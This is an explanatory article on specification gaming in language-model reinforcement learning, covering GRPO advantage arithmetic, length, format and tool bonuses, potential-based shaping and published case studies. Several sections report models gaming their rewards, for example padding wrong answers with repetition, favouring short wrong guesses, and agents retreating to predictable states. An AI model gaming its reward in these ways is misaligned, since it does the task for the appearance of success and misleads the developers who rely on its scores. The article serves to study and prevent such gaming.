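# Specification gaming when hand-designed constraints are combined with the task reward in language model training

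## Task rewards, hand-designed terms and where a constraint can be applied

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written but fails to do what the objective's designer wanted. It can appear in any system that learns by maximising a score, and one of its oldest sources is a bonus that was meant to help. Developers of large language models want correct answers, but they also want answers that are short, follow a fixed format or come from sensible use of a tool, so they routinely add rules that give bonuses and penalties for these things. Models often learn to satisfy the rules without doing what the developers intended.

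### The training loop

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It first learns to do this by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and replaces imitation with scoring. For a single prompt, one step of training runs like this:

1. The developer picks the prompt, for instance a maths problem with a known answer.
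2. The model writes a group of complete outputs, or rollouts, for that prompt. Each token is a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
3. A program scores each rollout. The score for doing the task itself is the task reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training algorithm compares each rollout's score with the rest of its group. It then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of above-average rollouts become more probable and the tokens of below-average rollouts less so.

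*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, reports a training run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored outputs. Over that run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The comparison in step 4 has a standard form, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The two methods dominate current practice, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of rollout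 *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage reinforces the rollout, a negative one suppresses it, and the size sets how strongly. (The full objective also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift away from a reference copy, but neither changes the arithmetic here.)

Take a maths model as the running example. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its developer would like every answer to stay under 4,000 tokens. Suppose it writes four rollouts for one problem:

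| Rollout | Answer | Length in tokens | Task reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 2,500 | 1 | +1 |
| B | correct | 9,000 | 1 | +1 |
| C | wrong | 3,000 | 0 | −1 |
| D | wrong | 12,000 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Rollout B gets the same advantage as A, even though it ran to more than twice the limit. The algorithm also can't distinguish B's useful tokens from its padding, because the reward is given once, at the end, and all 9,000 tokens share it.

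If only A had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A would get +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. A success gets a larger value when successes are rarer in the group. If all four had been correct, every difference from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with images as well as text, does so because its scores come from a language model judge, whose scores for the same answer vary slightly between readings. Dividing by a small standard deviation would amplify that noise into a training signal. It can also amplify a small bonus that a developer adds on purpose.

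### Specification gaming before language models

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, who describe it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and they expect the problem to get worse as algorithms improve, because stronger algorithms can find loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

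*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives a clear early example of a bonus meant to help that went wrong. An agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal that was far away and hard to reach by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded it for driving towards the goal. Because they did not punish it for driving away, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

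Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show why with a toy version. An agent moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per move and earning 100 for reaching the goal at the end. A bonus then adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. The bonus was supposed to speed up learning, but it changed which behaviour was best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures of this sort to the form of the bonus and proved that one form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

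OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward given on the way to the real objective. The targets did serve that function, but they were part of the game's own scoring, which the researchers had assumed would track finishing the race. The boat agent therefore exploited a bad proxy for the task, unlike the bicycle agent, which exploited a reward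 that designers had added to the task.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* formally defines a pair of rewards as hackable if some change in behaviour can raise the stand-in reward while lowering the true one. If the agent can choose any randomised behaviour, two genuinely different rewards are always hackable unless one of them is constant. This result leaves open whether training will find the bad behaviour. When the set of available behaviours is finite, non-trivial pairs that are not hackable always exist.

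### What the task reward leaves out

Despite that record, rewarding only correct answers has a drawback. A 0-or-1 score for correctness doesn't measure cost, readability, format or tool use, and reinforcement learning will let all of these drift.

Output length is the clearest example. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Microsoft reasoning model's outputs grew from about 4,000 tokens to 14,000 in 100 steps of GRPO, even though its reward already gave less credit for long correct answers. Much of this growth seems unnecessary. On 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that the trained model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, its longer outputs were more likely to be wrong. Because this compares outputs to the same problem, the result can't be explained by harder problems producing both longer outputs and more wrong answers.

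Some length is useful, though. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the benchmark CL-bench from 22.8 to 24.6 and made the model's reasoning much longer. The researchers then tried a length penalty that began at 8,000 tokens. The penalty worked as designed, cutting the median reasoning length to about 4,000 tokens, but accuracy fell to 20.9, lower than before reinforcement learning. This result comes from one ablation on one benchmark.

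DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for accuracy and format only, and the model mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning, which made it hard to read. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency declined steadily without this reward and remained stable with it. With the reward, maths performance stayed about level and coding performance dropped slightly, which DeepSeek accepted because the text was more readable.

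Grading often depends on format rules, because a program has to find an answer before it can check it. DeepSeek therefore required maths answers in a marked box. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, describes a similar scheme in which an output that breaks the format gets 0 and no further grading, while one that follows it gets 0.1 and is then graded. Such schemes make it harder to separate the task reward from the hand-designed rules. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, describes the rule-based rewards in GRPO training as coming from hand-crafted constraints and task-specific heuristics, a description that also covers the correctness check. Some teams leave format out of the reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration.

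Agents, which call tools such as search engines over many turns, are trained with more rules. *Long-MDR* penalises behaviour such as giving up after very few tool calls, because long rollouts can waste computing time on stalled reasoning or repeated searches. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) trains a coding agent whose task reward is 1 if its patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and adds separate penalties for long turns and tool errors.

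Developers also add terms to stop gaming that they expect the rest of the reward to encourage. *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic-centred model, rewards an answer for the fraction of the user's instructions it satisfies, then subtracts penalties for repetition, for being too short or too long, and for text in the wrong script. The paper justifies these penalties on the grounds that rule-based rewards remain open to hacking, but the penalties are hand-written rules and could be hacked too. Yang and colleagues argue that every shaping term gives the model something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

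A heuristic constraint is any hand-designed rule of this kind, whatever its purpose. When a developer converts the rule into points and adds them to the task reward, those points are an added term. This is the usual choice, but a developer can also apply the rule elsewhere in the training loop.

### Where a constraint can act

The first place a constraint can be applied is the reward. For the maths model, the developer could give 1 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for any answer under 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek adds accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. *Long-MDR* adjusts the judge's score with bonuses and penalties, but gives 0 to any rollout with more than one tool call in any round, whatever its answer. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* adds its penalties directly to the advantage of the tokens in the offending turn, rather than to the reward, and clips the combined term to between −0.25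 and 0.25. This targets the fault more precisely, but the numbers are still hand-picked, and the penalties still trade off against the task reward in the update.

A filter removes some rollouts from the update, so training neither reinforces nor suppresses them directly. With a 4,000-token limit, it would discard every longer answer and score the rest only for correctness.

The constraint can also be applied while the model is writing. For the maths model, this means stopping generation at 4,000 tokens. This approach works well for rules about form. Yang and colleagues describe constrained decoding, in which software masks out any next token that would break a required grammar or call a function that does not exist. The output is then well formed by construction, so the reward needs no term for form. A length cap also guarantees that its limit is met, but an answer cut off before its conclusion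 will normally score 0 for correctness, so the task reward discourages long answers even without an explicit length penalty.

Finally, the developer can choose which rollouts to train on. For the maths model, they could sample 16 rollouts per problem instead of 8 and train on only the 8 shortest. Shrivastava and colleagues call this method Group Filtered Policy Optimization. They compute advantages among the rollouts they keep and set the advantage of the rest to zero. In the group of four above, keeping the two shortest would leave A at +1 and C at −1, and B would no longer gain anything from being correct. Dropping every rollout over 4,000 tokens would give the same result for that group. If every rollout were over the limit, though, this would leave nothing to learn from, while ranking by length would still keep the shortest.

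Developers can select questions as well as rollouts. *Reasoning Curriculum* trains only on questions for which the group contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer, since any other group has no differences in reward to learn from. The developer of the maths model could likewise favour problems that the model sometimes solves in under 4,000 tokens.

Constraints on generation and on selection are both sampling-time constraints. They change what the model writes or what it learns from, but leave the task reward unchanged. The rule can still put pressure on the model. Shrivastava and colleagues call their selection step an implicit form of reward shaping, and a model that trains only on its shortest answers is under pressure to be short, whatever the formula for its reward.

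## Calculating what an added term will reward before training

A developer who adds a constraint to the reward can predict much of its effect from a few accuracy estimates and some arithmetic. Suppose the developer of the maths model gives a bonus of 0.2 to any answer under 4,000 tokens, right or wrong.

### The exchange rate between the bonus and accuracy

A bonus of 0.2 looks safe. A correct long answer earns 1 and a wrong short one earns 0.2, so no wrong answer can outrank a correct one. But that ranking applies to finished outputs. Training adjusts how the model goes about answering, and each way of answering succeeds only some of the time, so the number that matters is the average reward. If short answers are correct with probability $p_S$ and long ones with probability $p_L$, a bonus of *b* makes short answers more rewarding whenever

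$$p_S + b > p_L$$

Suppose long answers are correct 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. With *b* = 0.2, short answers earn a higher average reward once their accuracy passes 40%. A model that switched from long answers at 60% accuracy to short ones at 41% would raise its average reward from 0.60 to 0.61 but lose almost a third of its correct answers. By setting *b*, the developer chooses how much accuracy the model can lose by switching to short answers before its average reward falls.

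The comparison applies to each question separately, because a model can learn to answer some questions briefly and others at length. Hard questions are therefore the most vulnerable to gaming. If long reasoning succeeds 15% of the time, it earns 0.15 on average, while a one-word guess that is never right earns 0.2 from the added term. A model that learns to guess on such questions also stops producing the rare correct answers that training could have reinforced.

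The same calculation applies to a penalty that grows with length. If the penalty is 0.02 per thousand tokens, a 9,000-token answer loses 0.13 more than a 2,500-token one, so the longer approach has to be 13 percentage points more accurate to make up for the penalty. Bonuses also add up. With bonuses of 0.2 for brevity, 0.1 for format and 0.1 for a tool call, an output can earn 0.4 without attempting the problem.

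The size of an added reward relative to the task reward matters only where the rewarded behaviour competes with accuracy. Putting the answer in a marked box barely competes with it, so a format bonus of 0.1, the amount *Magistral* uses, should not lead the model to trade accuracy for the bonus. Brevity does compete, because reasoning takes tokens. Before training, the developer can estimate accuracy with and without a length limit by sampling answers from the starting model under both conditions. These are only starting values, since training may improve the model's short answers.

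### Why a small weight may not stay small

Making the bonus tiny limits its influence if the advantage is a rollout's reward minus the group average, because training then follows the average reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of making the bonus tiny.

Take a question so hard that all four rollouts are wrong. With the task reward alone, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Now let one of the four be short enough to earn the bonus. The rewards are *b*, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is *b*/4, and their standard deviation is

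$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left[\left(\tfrac{3b}{4}\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{b}{4}\right)^2\right]} = \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{4}\,b \approx 0.433\,b$$

The short answer's advantage is 0.75*b* divided by 0.433*b*, or about 1.73. Each of the others gets −0.25*b* divided by 0.433*b*, or about −0.58. The *b* cancels. A group with one correct answer and three wrong ones has the same advantages, so training pushes the model towards a short wrong answer as strongly as it would towards the only correct one.

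| Group of four | Rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, no bonus | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58 (three times) | +0.75, −0.25 (three times) |
| All wrong, one short, *b* = 0.2 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58 (three times) | +0.15, −0.05 (three times) |
| All wrong, one short, *b* = 0.01 | 0.01, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58 (three times) | +0.0075, −0.0025 (three times) |

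*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general formula for the advantage when rewards take two values. If *k* of the *G* rollouts get the higher value, each of them has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each of the rest has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. In a group of 16 wrong answers, if only one rollout gets the bonus, its advantage is +3.87.

Two implementation details change the numbers slightly. Some training code computes the standard deviation with *G* − 1 instead of *G*, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5 for the group of four. Most code also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) works through this correction for a constant of one millionth. With that constant, *b* in the example would have to fall to about two millionths before the advantage halved.

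If the model solves a question with probability *p*, all *G* rollouts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that probability is 66% at 5% accuracy and less than 0.1% at 60% accuracy. The bonus therefore has the most influence on hard questions, where the task reward gives the least guidance.

This division can reverse the result expected from the exchange rate. Suppose long answers to some question are right 5% of the time, short ones are never right, and the developer sets *b* at 0.01. Long answers earn more on average, 0.05 against 0.01. But if the model currently writes half its answers short and samples groups of four, about 90% of groups contain no correct answer. Most of those groups contain both lengths, and the short answers get the positive advantages. Averaged over all groups, the push towards short answers is more than ten times as strong as the push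 towards long ones. Without the division, the update favours long answers, as expected from the exchange rate.

The bonus works much better in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. In the four-rollout example from the previous section, a bonus of 0.2 changes the rewards to 1.2 for A (correct and short), 1 for B (correct and long), 0.2 for C (wrong and short) and 0 for D (wrong and long). The advantages become about +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. Training reinforces the short correct answer more than the long one and still suppresses both wrong answers, as the developer intended.

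The cancellation returns when every answer is correct. *CONCUR* (2026) describes a group of eight correct responses in which seven have the same score on a secondary measure and one scores slightly lower. The lower one gets an advantage of −2.47 however small the gap. Under the paper's scheme, which standardises each reward separately and then adds the results, a wrong answer in a group with four right and four wrong gets about −1.87. A correct answer with a slightly lower secondary score can therefore be penalised more than a wrong answer. The effect is most extreme in groups of two, where standardising keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

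Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when the reward is always 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to recommend items, calculates that the scaling then varies by a factor of at most 1.51 in groups of eight. But if the reward is a fraction, such as the share of people who named an item, a recommendation that matches one person out of 40 can receive the same advantage as one that matches all 40. One of the paper's runs diverged under this scaling, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled for output length, so they treat the calculation as a worst case. As a compromise, they describe dividing by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch of prompts.

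Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation most directly. The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator, and earned 10 points for success. Wang added a reward for predicting the next observation, equal to 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next. The agents drifted towards familiar situations where prediction was easy. Their prediction accuracy approached 100%, and their success rate fell to about zero. Cutting the coefficient to 0.03 and then to 0.01 made no difference. Final success rates for the three coefficients were 1%, 0% and 1%, compared with 49.5% for an agent without the extra reward.

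Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to 51.6%. An agent trained with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the reward did not help even without the division. When Wang tried random rewards of matching variance, which the agent could not influence, success fell to 23.4% but did not collapse. This suggests that amplified noise is damaging even when there is nothing to exploit. Many of these comparisons used a single random seed, but the gap between 1% and 50% is far larger than the variation between evaluations.

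Amplification can also help. Gwak and Ritter trained a small model on 30 competition problems without reference answers, rewarding each response that agreed with the majority answer. They adjusted the rewards of agreeing responses by at most 0.05 in either direction, based on how the model's uncertainty varied over the text. When every response in a group agrees, the majority reward alone produces no update, but normalisation scales the small adjustment up to a full-strength update. The best version raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points over the same training without the adjustment. The gain is modest and comes from one small model, but it shows that a full-strength secondary signal is not harmful in itself. The effect depends on which responses the signal favours and on whether the unanimous answer is right, which agreement does not guarantee.

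The simplest way to make the coefficient mean what it appears to mean is to drop the division. In the all-wrong group with *b* = 0.2, the short answer then gets +0.15 and the others −0.05, a fifth of what a correct answer would produce. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a noisy reward model did the scoring, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. Training still moves towards short wrong answers, though more slowly, because the bonus is still the only signal in an all-wrong group. The exchange rate is also unchanged, so a bonus of 0.2 still makes it worthwhile to give up on any question with a success rate below 20%.

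### Potential-based shaping

In both calculations, the added term changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of added reward never does this. Their theorem applies to any agent that moves through a series of states by taking actions, including a language model, whose state is the prompt plus the text so far and whose action is the next token.

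The designer chooses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, typically an estimate of how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The theorem states that every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

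On the toy track from the previous section, a bonus of 3 points for each step towards the goal made it possible to gain points by going back and forth. In Klassen's corrected version, the potential rises by 3 at each position, so a step forward gains 3 points and a step back loses 3. With the penalty of 1 point per move, a round trip loses 2 points, as it would with no bonus.

For an episode that ends after *N* steps, the proof is short. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaped rewards along the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

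$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[ r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum adds each intermediate potential when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so only the starting and final potentials remain. The starting potential Φ(*s*₀) doesn't depend on what the agent does. If the final potential Φ(*s_N*) is zero, the shaping lowers the total reward of every episode from that start by Φ(*s*₀), so the ranking of all policies, including mediocre ones, stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal behaviour also stays near-optimal.

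The condition on the final potential is easy to overlook. Grześ gives a counterexample in which an episode can end in two states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Starting from a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward for any γ above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes the problem.

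The choice of Φ affects how fast the agent learns, but not which behaviour is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) relies on this in simulated robot tasks, where a small vision-language model judges which of two images looks closer to the goal. Its judgements are often wrong, but a bad potential can only slow learning. The ideal potential is the expected future reward under optimal play, which Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating. Computing it exactly would require having already solved the task, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate instead, and reports faster learning on Atari games.

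Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for an added reward of any other form, there is some task in which it changes the best behaviour. A designer who knows more about the particular task has more forms to choose from. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that harmless rewards exist outside the potential-based form. Its method compares running estimates of the value of different actions and adjusts the extra reward when it would change which action ranks highest. The method was developed because potential-based versions of an exploration bonus performed no better than the raw bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. Preserving the best policy does not guarantee that a training run will find it. The method also needs networks that estimate future reward, which GRPO does not use.

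### Why length, format and tool bonuses fall outside the theorem

With no discounting, the telescoping sum gives a simple test for terms added to a language model's reward. Every output to a given prompt starts from the same state, so a potential-based term with zero potential at the end must add the same total to all of them. A bonus of 0.2 for answers under 4,000 tokens fails this test because it adds 0.2 to some outputs and 0 to others. A format bonus fails for the same reason. A bonus of 0.05 per tool call also fails, since it adds 0.5 to an output with ten calls and nothing to an output with none. A potential-based version would have to subtract all the tool-call bonuses by the end of the output.

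The invariance theorem doesn't cover a whole-output bonus that varies between finished responses, even if the designer treats the bonus as the potential of the finished text. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does this with a bonus based on the model's reasoning. It sets the potential of the prompt to zero, so the shaping reward for the whole response is the potential of the final text. But a finished response is a terminal state, where the proof requires a potential of zero, and Grześ's counterexample shows the danger of letting the potential vary there. The bonus may still work well in practice, but without the theorem's guarantee.

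Wang's prediction reward resembles potential-based shaping more closely, since it is based on the difference between successive scores. These differences telescope, so over a whole episode they add at most 0.1 to a reward of 10. The shaping guarantee still fails, first because the theorem needs a potential that is independent of the policy, and the score depends on the agent's own predictions as well as the state. Second, the training code normalises rewards at each step across the group. This divides the individual differences before they can cancel, so their small total gives no protection.

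Even a correct potential-based term has no effect in GRPO if the developer sums it over the output and includes it in a single final reward. Every rollout in the group then receives the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes it. The term can affect training only if the developer assigns it to individual steps.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) comes close to this. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can identify the first step that fails. Kim and Yun use this to score each step of a proof, and apply the score to the step's first token. They interpret the scheme as a discrete approximation of potential-based shaping, in which the potential is the probability that the proof so far can lead to a complete one, and drops to zero after an error. With 64 attempts per theorem, one model's success rate rose from 56.7%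 to 59.2% on the benchmark MiniF2F but hardly changed on the harder ProofNet (19.1% to 19.0%). The approximation is loose because Kim and Yun credit each step with its own score and do not add up later rewards, a choice they made after the summed version trained unstably. Their signal also differs from a length or format rule because a valid proof step is evidence of progress on the task itself.

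A bonus can help even without the guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds, such as a bonus for picking up a key. They note that these rewards have no potential-based form. A bonus given once can still change which route the agent prefers, and a bonus given at every step can lead the agent to delay finishing so that it collects more reward. On a task that required a key and a door, extra rewards revised after short trial runs raised success from 2.3% to 97.6%. On a task that involved crossing a gap in lava, however, the first version of the extra reward was associated with a fall in success from 64.4% to 38.2%, although results varied widely between runs.

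### What shaping cannot do

Shaping theory assumes that the task reward is the whole objective. In the standard arrangement described in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the agent trains on the task reward plus an extra term, but researchers judge it on the task reward alone. The extra term is meant to help the agent find good behaviour sooner.

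The developer of the maths model wants the final model to prefer short answers for their own sake, and potential-based shaping can't produce that preference. If long answers are correct 60% of the time and short ones 50%, the best policy under the task reward writes long answers, and this remains true after shaping for any choice of Φ. If short and long answers were equally accurate, their average rewards would still be equal after shaping. To make the model prefer short answers, the developer must change what earns the most reward or apply the limit outside the reward.

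A brevity bonus that works therefore has to break the invariance that the theorem guarantees, but the developer can choose by how much. A developer willing to lose two percentage points of accuracy for a short answer should set *b* near 0.02, and should also drop the division by the standard deviation or find another way to stop the bonus from dominating in groups with equal task rewards. Giving the bonus only for correct answers avoids rewarding short wrong ones but still changes the objective.

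### Questions to ask of a proposed term

A developer can answer most of these from the reward formula and a few hundred sampled outputs.

- What is the cheapest output that earns the term in full? For the brevity bonus, it is a one-word guess or an empty answer.
- What does the term pay when the model fails the task? If several terms pay out on failure, add them together.
- How much accuracy could the model give up and still come out ahead? Check the hardest questions separately, because an average over all questions will hide the ones where giving up pays best.
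- In what share of groups will every rollout earn the same task reward, and does the training code divide by the standard deviation? If the share is large and the code divides, reducing the coefficient will not make the term weak there.
- Can one output collect the term more than once? If it can, work out what an output earns by repeating the rewarded action until it reaches the length limit.
- Would the developer accept the behaviour that maximises the combined reward, even if the model reached it by the least helpful route?

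## What models did with length and repetition terms

A length term can save a failing training run, but the model can later exploit it. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports both outcomes in one series of experiments.

### The cosine reward and the padding it produced

The first runs used a plain task reward for correctness. The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had already learned to write long reasoning by imitating a stronger model, and could write up to about 14,000 tokens per maths problem. During training, both wrote longer and longer outputs until many reached that limit. An output that stops at the limit usually has no final answer, so accuracy fell, at some points almost to zero. The share of outputs hitting the limit levelled off below 100%, which suggests that the limit itself acted as a length penalty, though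 one too weak to keep training stable.

Yeo and colleagues then made the reward depend on length as well as correctness. Short correct answers earn the most, followed by long correct answers, then long wrong answers, and short wrong answers earn the least. Correct answers lose reward as they get longer, which saves tokens. Wrong answers gain reward as they get longer, on the theory that a model should keep thinking about a problem it is likely to get wrong. Between the shortest and longest outputs the reward follows half a cosine wave:

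$$R(L) = r_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *L* is the length of the output, $r_{\text{start}}$ is the reward at length zero and $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward just short of the limit $L_{\max}$. Correct and wrong answers have separate start and end values. The main settings give these rewards:

| Output length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
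|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | +2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | −10.00 | −10.00 |

With this reward, length and training accuracy became much more stable on the Llama model, and benchmark scores improved.

The results depended heavily on the settings. In one run, the reward for a correct answer rose with length, from 0 to 10, and wrong answers received 0. Outputs grew dramatically longer, and benchmark scores suffered because the model often failed to finish within the limit. Other runs kept the original slopes but changed the reward for a correct answer. Outputs became longer when this reward was smaller relative to the penalty for a wrong answer. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as a kind of learned risk aversion, which is consistent with the arithmetic. If a very short answer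 scores 2 when right and -10 when wrong, the model must be right 83% of the time to break even. If a right answer scores 10 instead, the model breaks even at 50%.

With more training, the model learned to avoid the penalty for short wrong answers by repeating itself on hard questions, which lengthened its outputs without making it better at solving them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. This exploit is easy to predict from the table. When the model can't solve a problem, padding its wrong answer from 3,584 tokens to 10,752 gains about 7 points, while the same padding on a correct answer loses only 0.7. Yeo and colleagues trained with PPO, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can't be the cause.

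To counter this, they added a second term that penalises repetition. A program scans the output for any run of 40 tokens that appeared earlier in it and deducts 0.05 for each token in the repeated run. Without discounting, 200 repeated tokens lose 10 points, as much as the full gain from lengthening a wrong answer. Penalising the repeated tokens worked better than making a single deduction at the end, presumably because it applied the penalty where the fault occurred. The penalty made outputs shorter and raised benchmark scores.

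The two terms worked best with different discount factors, because a slightly lower one for repetition kept that penalty close to the repeated tokens. These are the scores for the Llama model with both terms active:

| Discount for correctness and length | Discount for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
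| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

The result in the last row is worse than with no reinforcement learning. The correctness reward was discounted so steeply that early steps towards an answer received almost no reward, and the model abandoned approaches that did not succeed quickly.

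The Qwen model's results are evidence for adding terms to the reward. Training it with the plain reward after the imitation stage collapsed, and Yeo and colleagues left that run out of their comparison. With the cosine reward and the repetition penalty, its average over four benchmarks rose from 47.3 to 49.7. However, the length term needed a second term to limit its exploitation, and the two interact. When training accuracy was low, the cosine reward pushed length up harder, the model padded more, and the repetition penalty had to be stronger. The exploit came from giving longer wrong answers a higher reward, which a length term does not have to do.

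### Repetition in later work

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3 models with a simpler reward for length. It gave 1 for a correct answer, plus the fraction of the maximum length used. Outputs grew as intended, but later in training the growth tended to come with more repetition of the same steps. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, had tried the same formula. Their model's outputs grew so fast that 52.9% hit the length limit by step 54.

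Repetition doesn't prove that a model is exploiting a length reward. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with ordinary GRPO exceeded its length limit in 10.7% of outputs. Much of the excess length came from rechecking answers the model had already reached, or from loops in which each repetition of a phrase made the next more likely. Their method, which penalises length, cut the figure to 0.1%.

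### Brevity collapse

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) first encountered the opposite problem while training a 32-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions. They used a penalty that grew as outputs approached the length limit. Average length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then recovered to 465. That is a reasonable length for a multiple-choice explanation, but some responses were badly written and seemed to contain made-up material. Length became unstable after step 500 and dropped sharply after step 600.

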